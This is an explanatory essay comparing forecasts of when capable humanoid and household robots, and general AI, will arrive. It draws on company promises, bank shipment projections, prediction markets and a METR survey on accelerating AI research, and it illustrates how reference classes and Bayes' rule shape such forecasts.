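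Musk now plans to start selling Optimus to the public at the end of 2027, according to China Money Network's *Morgan Stanley Raises China Humanoid Robot Shipment Forecast Amid Accelerated Adoption* (2026). The robot maker 1X took orders for NEO, a $20,000 home humanoid, and promised deliveries in 2026. Traders on Manifold's *1X NEO humanoid robot ships to first consumer homes* gave NEO a 9% chance of reaching any home by the end of June.

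Rodney Brooks expects much slower progress. In January 2026, he repeated a prediction that the dexterity of humanoids in actual use would remain "pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036, though he added that it might improve markedly by then.

Banks and market research firms forecast how many humanoids companies will sell, not what the robots will be able to do. The table includes forecasts from Bank of America Institute, from Interact Analysis' *Humanoid Robot Revenue to Reach $15bn by 2035* (2026), and from Goldman Sachs, as reported in 龙's *高盛将人形机器人市场规模预测上调4倍，电商仓库和汽车生产线最快应用*. Morgan Stanley's figures come from its *Humanoids* (2025) and from Investing.com's *Humanoid robots seen as $5 trillion global opportunity at Morgan Stanley* (2025). The Metaculus ranges cover the middle half of its users' combined forecast.

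| Forecaster and source | Milestone | Date or probability | Date of forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1X, in Manifold | First NEO robots delivered to homes | 2026 | 2025 |
| Musk, in China Money Network | Optimus on sale to the public | End of 2027 | 2026 |
| Manifold | A robot makes coffee in an unfamiliar house | 73% before 2029 | May 2026 |
| Metaculus | Tesla's robots available to US consumers | May 2029 (July 2027 to June 2033) | October 2025 |
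| Metaculus | Robot on sale for under $20,000 that learns tasks from video | 74% before 2030 | Mid-2026 |
| Manifold | Household robot that meets the strict criteria above | 49% before 2030 | December 2025 |
| Metaculus | Reliable and general household robot | April 2032 (March 2029 to December 2037) | Late 2025 |
| Brooks | Affordable robot that can get around almost any US home | 2035 at the earliest | 2018 |
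| Brooks | Humanoids in use with hands that approach human dexterity | After 2036 | 2025 |
| Metaculus | Robot on sale that can safely change a diaper unaided | July 2041 (November 2033 to September 2061) | Late 2025 |
| Interact Analysis | Over 700,000 humanoids shipped in a year | 2035 | May 2026 |
| Goldman Sachs, in 龙 | About 6.5 million humanoids shipped in a year | 2035 | September 2026 |
| Bank of America Institute | 10 million humanoids shipped in a year | 2035 | 2026 |
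| Morgan Stanley, in *Humanoid robots seen as $5 trillion global opportunity at Morgan Stanley* | 13 million humanoids in use | 2035 | April 2025 |
| Morgan Stanley | About a billion humanoids in use, 90% of them in industry and commerce | 2050 | May 2025 |

The two forecasts closest to a humanoid assistant are for a reliable household robot, and they roughly agree. One gives about a 50% chance of such a robot by the end of 2029, and the other has a median of 2032. Neither requires a human shape, so a wheeled machine with arms could satisfy both. Both forecasts are a year old, so the forecasters had not seen Gemini Robotics 2.5 or METR's findings on the pace of AI progress.

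Forecasts have moved in both directions. On Manifold, the chance of a reliable household robot before 2030 fell from 67% in January 2025 to 49% in December, and one trader attributed the drop to longer timelines in general. On Metaculus, the chance of the cheap robot that learns from video rose from 42% in October 2025 to 74% by mid-2026. Users there pointed out that many humanoids already cost less than $20,000. The question therefore depends mostly on learning from video, and a robot could meet its criteria while still being too slow or unreliable to clean a house.

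### What the banks assume

Goldman Sachs expects companies to ship 75,000 humanoids in 2026, 890,000 in 2030 and 6.5 million in 2035. This implies growth of 86% a year until 2030 and 49% a year after that. Bank of America assumes growth of 86% a year for the whole decade from 2025. Interact Analysis expects growth to speed up only in 2032, and its forecast for 2035 is about a ninth of Goldman's. Goldman's and Interact Analysis's forecasts both imply revenue of about $21,000 per robot, so the gap between them comes from how many robots they expect customers to want.

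Recent short-term forecasts have been too low. Shanghai Stock Exchange (2026) reports that Morgan Stanley began 2026 by forecasting 14,000 humanoids for China that year. The bank doubled the figure, then raised it to 50,000 in June. Counterpoint counted over 38,000 shipments worldwide in the first nine months, most of them Chinese, so the first two figures were clearly too low. But most of the robots shipped in the first half of the year went to entertainment, research and data production, so the bank underestimated demand for humanoids but not necessarily their usefulness.

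Long-term forecasts have changed even more. In January 2024, Goldman Sachs (2024) raised its estimate of the humanoid market in 2035 from $6 billion to $38 billion, and in 2026 it raised the estimate again, to $138 billion. The forecast for 2035 grew 23-fold in under four years. Each increase may have been reasonable, but a forecast this unstable should come with a very wide range.

Prof G Media's *Why Tech Is Irrationally Obsessed With Humanoid Robots* objects that Morgan Stanley's forecast of a billion robots would require growth of 69% a year for 25 years, while smartphone use grew by 30–40% a year for nine years at its peak. The required rate is so high partly because it assumes a start of about 2,000 robots, and companies shipped at least 13,000 in 2025 alone. Starting from 16,000, the required rate is 56%. Starting from Morgan Stanley's figure of 13 million in 2035, it is 34%, which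 is within the smartphone range but would have to last for 15 years instead of nine.

The banks' large forecasts are a poor guide to how many humanoids will be in homes. If 90% of a billion humanoids work in industry and commerce in 2050, about 100 million are left for everything else. For the United States, Morgan Stanley forecasts 40,000 humanoids by 2030 and 8 million by 2040. Brooks mentions the head of a humanoid company who expects them in 10% of American households by 2030. That would be about 13 million homes, more than 300 times Morgan Stanley's 2030 forecast for all uses. A Morgan Stanley analyst said people would not want a humanoid at home until it was safe enough, which might take five or ten years.

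Goldman also expects warehouses and car plants to use humanoids first. According to 金融界's *高盛预计具身智能2030至2035年迎大规模商业化拐点，2035年全球出货量近648万台* (2026), Goldman expects trials in industry and commerce from 2027 to 2029 and large-scale sales between 2030 and 2035.

One Metaculus forecast is hard to reconcile with the evidence above. In late 2025, 23 users answering *How many units of humanoid robots will be cumulatively sold globally* (2024) expected companies to sell 3.47 million humanoids for household tasks before 2031. If shipments grow steadily between Goldman's figures for 2026 and 2030, total shipments for all purposes over those five years would be only about 1.8 million. The household forecast deserves little weight because so few people contributed to it.

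Many of the forecasters have something to gain. Goldman warned investors in its 2024 report that it "may have a conflict of interest", and in its 2026 report it gave clients a list of companies that could profit from robots. Morgan Stanley raised its target price for the parts supplier Leaderdrive in the same report in which it raised its forecast. According to Prof G Media, Musk has promised that Optimus will account for 80% of Tesla's value. Brooks also has an interest, because his company Robust AI sells a different kind of robot to warehouses and factories. Users of prediction platforms have less at stake but may know less about robots.

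### Forecasts for AI in general

Some of the earliest dates in public debate come from forecasts about AI in general, and most of those forecasts leave out physical work. People define "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) in different ways.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Date or probability | Does it include physical work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg, co-founder of Google DeepMind | "Minimal AGI" | 65% before 2028, provisionally | No |
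| Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind | The full range of human cognitive abilities | 2028 or 2029 | No |
| Dwarkesh Patel, podcaster | AI equal to the best experts in every field | By 2030 | Not explicitly |
| Users of Metaculus | First general AI system | November 2030 (March 2028 to October 2036) | Yes, as one of several tests |
| Ege Erdil, AI researcher | Full automation | Median 2040 | Yes, if it covers all jobs |
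| Forecasting Research Institute's panel | AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median 2050 for experts, 2047 for superforecasters | No |

Digg reported Legg's estimate in *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026), and The Free Press Journal reported Hassabis's in *'It's Soon'* (2026). Patel had expected superintelligence to take most of a decade or longer, but said in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) that he had changed his mind. Erdil gave the 2040 date two weeks later in a debate that Patel published, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026). He also gave a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029.

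The panel's dates in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) look like an outlier partly because its milestone is much harder than Legg's. A single desk job in which AI falls short would delay it. The Forecasting Research Institute polled the panel in April and May, before most of the evidence of acceleration came out. The medians assume that the milestone will arrive this century.

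The Metaculus question (Anthony, 2020) is the most relevant to robots. To count as general, one AI system must pass a two-hour conversation test in which human judges deliberately challenge it. When connected to suitable robot hardware, it must also assemble a detailed model car from written instructions. In October 2025, the median forecast was June 2033. It has since moved to November 2030, more than two and a half years earlier.

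Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the Metaculus question, has an expected date of 2036. Part of the gap may be because Metaculus reports a median while Manifold reports an average, which a few very late dates can make years later.

The *AI 2027* scenario shows how quickly such forecasts can change. A later model from the same team put the full automation of coding several years later than the scenario did, but METR estimates that progress has since moved ahead of the original timeline.

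### The 2025 survey on a threefold acceleration

A forecast that relies on runaway AI progress needs a probability for that acceleration. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* reports an August 2025 pilot survey on this, conducted with the Forecasting Research Institute. It covered ten superforecasters and eight people with experience in AI research or in forecasting AI progress, whom METR calls experts.

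The main question used "effective compute", which measures how much more computing power the old methods would have needed to match a new model. If a new model uses twice the computing power, and its methods also halve the amount needed, effective compute has grown fourfold. The survey asked for the probability that effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024.

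The experts' median was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. When METR asked them to suppose that AI did better than human researchers on month-long, open-ended projects, the two groups nearly agreed, at 20.5% and 18%. Supposing that AI succeeded at day-long tasks hardly changed their answers, because many already expected AI to master those by 2027.

Superforecasters and experts disagreed far more about the consequences. The survey asked about four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving in a year. The superforecasters' median probability was below 0.5% for each, and the experts' was above 18%. The gap remained even when they were asked to suppose a threefold or tenfold acceleration. Experts generally took such an acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived and would transform the economy, while superforecasters expected physical barriers and human intervention to hinder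 this. This is much the same disagreement as the one over whether faster AI research would soon produce capable robots.

The superforecasters' 8% looks too low now that METR has found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. But a doubling at one company is still well short of the survey's threshold, which is an average of three times the old pace over two years. The last two-year period that could count runs from the start of 2027 to the end of 2028. If progress starts that period at twice the old pace and speeds up steadily, it must reach four times the old pace by the end to meet the threshold.

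Better methods would also have to account for nearly all of the speedup, because METR found no faster growth in Anthropic's training compute. Suppose training compute normally grows 4.5-fold a year and methods improve threefold, so that effective compute, the product of the two, grows 13.5-fold. Tripling the pace would fit three years of that growth into one, which is 13.5³, or about 2,500-fold. If training compute still grows 4.5-fold, methods must improve about 550-fold in a year, which would take nearly six years at the old pace.

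The evidence from late 2026 therefore favors the experts' estimate of 20% over the superforecasters' 8%, but it does not make the acceleration likely. The survey was too small to support a more precise conclusion. METR calls the results only suggestive, and some participants' answers differed by several orders of magnitude.

### Illustration: from 10% to 25%

Most careful forecasters begin with a reference class, a set of similar past cases, and find out how often those cases succeeded. They then adjust that rate for evidence about the present case, such as a new training method or a successful trial.

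Suppose, for illustration, that companies have kept one in ten promises to deliver a capable robot on time, and that evidence like today's appears for 60% of kept promises and 20% of broken ones. Out of 100 promises, the evidence would appear for 6 of the 10 kept and 18 of the 90 broken. A promise with this evidence would therefore have a 6 in 24, or 25%, chance of being kept.

The same calculation is quicker with odds. One in ten is odds of 1 to 9, and evidence three times as likely under success turns this into 3 to 9, which is again 25%. This is Bayes' rule:

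odds after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence if the promise will be kept ÷ its probability if not)

The hard part is judging the ratio. A polished video of a robot folding laundry is weak evidence because companies that fail also make such videos. If 90% of the successful companies and 60% of the others had released one, the ratio would be only 1.5, and the chance of success would rise from 10% to 14%. An independent report of a month's unsupervised work in strangers' homes would be much stronger evidence, since few companies that were about to fail could achieve that.

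Forecasters can also count the same evidence twice. If two independent results are each three times as likely under success as under failure, together they multiply the odds of success by nine. But if a robot does well at both sorting brackets and sweeping because it uses the same new AI model, the second result adds less than the first. A rise in a prediction market adds nothing if traders were only reacting to a demonstration the forecaster has already counted.

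### How the choice of past cases changes the answer

Humanoid assistants have no official reference class, so the table applies the same calculation to several possible ones. Executives gave 18 dates for self-driving cars that fell due by 2025, and none was met. Because that record doesn't prove success is impossible, a common correction adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, which gives an estimated 1 in 20 chance of meeting such a date.

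| Reference class | Share kept on time | After evidence 3× as likely under success | After evidence 10× as likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executives' dates for self-driving cars | 5%, after the correction | 14% | 34% |
| The illustration above | 10% | 25% | 53% |
| Musk's predictions about Tesla, 2019–2021 | 19% | 41% | 70% |
| No relevant past cases, so even odds | 50% | 75% | 91% |

With equally strong evidence, the probability ranges from 14% to 75% depending on what humanoids are compared with, so two people can agree about every robotics experiment and still disagree about the forecast. On a Metaculus question about mass production of Tesla's humanoids, one user gave a 1% chance in 2024, citing Tesla's history of delays. Another gave 99.9%, relying on Musk's statements in an earnings call.

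Sales forecasts depend just as much on which product humanoids are compared with. Prof G Media compares them with robot vacuums, which only 15% of American households own 24 years after the first successful models. Air fryers came out eight years later and are in two thirds of households. Humanoids might sell like air fryers if they did chores well and were cheap enough, or like robot vacuums if they did chores badly, but a forecaster can't tell from the comparison which kind companies will build.

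A robot that will probably miss its promised date may still arrive later. Tesla's cars began carrying passengers without a driver about nine years after the date Musk first gave. Someone who gives Optimus a 25% chance of meeting its date could reasonably give it a much higher chance of arriving within five or ten years after that.

### Does the old record apply to a new method?

If older humanoids such as ASIMO failed because engineers had to program each movement, their failures are weak evidence about robots that learn. Forecasters could be underestimating these newer robots, as they underestimated AI in mathematics.

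State of AI, which publishes yearly predictions about the industry, wrongly forecast that investors would lose interest in humanoids. It says it gave too much weight to the lack of a proven product and too little to investors' excitement about new AI models. The forecast was about investment rather than the robots' abilities, and State of AI now recommends treating these as separate questions.

The case for keeping the discount is that earlier forecasters had new methods too. Executives promised self-driving cars just after deep learning had transformed computer vision. They were right that the method was powerful but underestimated how long it would take to handle rare situations and build a service. A new learning method also doesn't change a company's reasons for announcing an early date.

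Brooks argues in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* that people confuse the pace of research with the pace of adoption. He estimates that a new idea takes 10 to 20 years to become a solid laboratory demonstration, that software then typically takes 20 years or more to spread, and that hardware takes longer. By mid-2026 he thought his own earliest dates for home robots (2030 for an expensive one and 2035 for an affordable one) might be too early, because no laboratory had demonstrated one yet.

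Forecasts from such rules depend on the chosen start date. Brooks himself began building humanoids in 1992, so the technology has had more than 30 years if we count from then. Counting from the first robots controlled by large AI models would imply a much longer wait.

Even machines that work well can spread slowly. A contributor to Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* visited a university where wheeled robots delivered lunch, and wrote that they seemed about to be everywhere. Six years later, the company behind them was much bigger but the robots were still not everywhere, even though they had needed no major hardware breakthrough. The contributor suspected that repairs, human labour and thin profit margins were slowing their spread. Denain and Rivière point out that even if robots became capable overnight, factories would need time to build them.

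A forecaster can give some weight to the view that the past record still applies and some to the view that it doesn't. For example, they might see a 70% chance that the old pattern still holds, in which case one promise in ten is kept, and a 30% chance that the new method has broken it, in which case the odds of success are even. The overall chance of success is then 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 50% = 22%.

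Another approach is to forecast each part of the promise separately. The new method is a good reason to discount old failures when forecasting what a robot can learn to do in a laboratory. It is a much weaker reason when forecasting how long robot hands will last, when regulators will allow a heavy walking robot near children, or how soon a factory will produce a million robots. Past delays should therefore count for more in a forecast of mass ownership than in a forecast of the first robot that can clean a stranger's kitchen.
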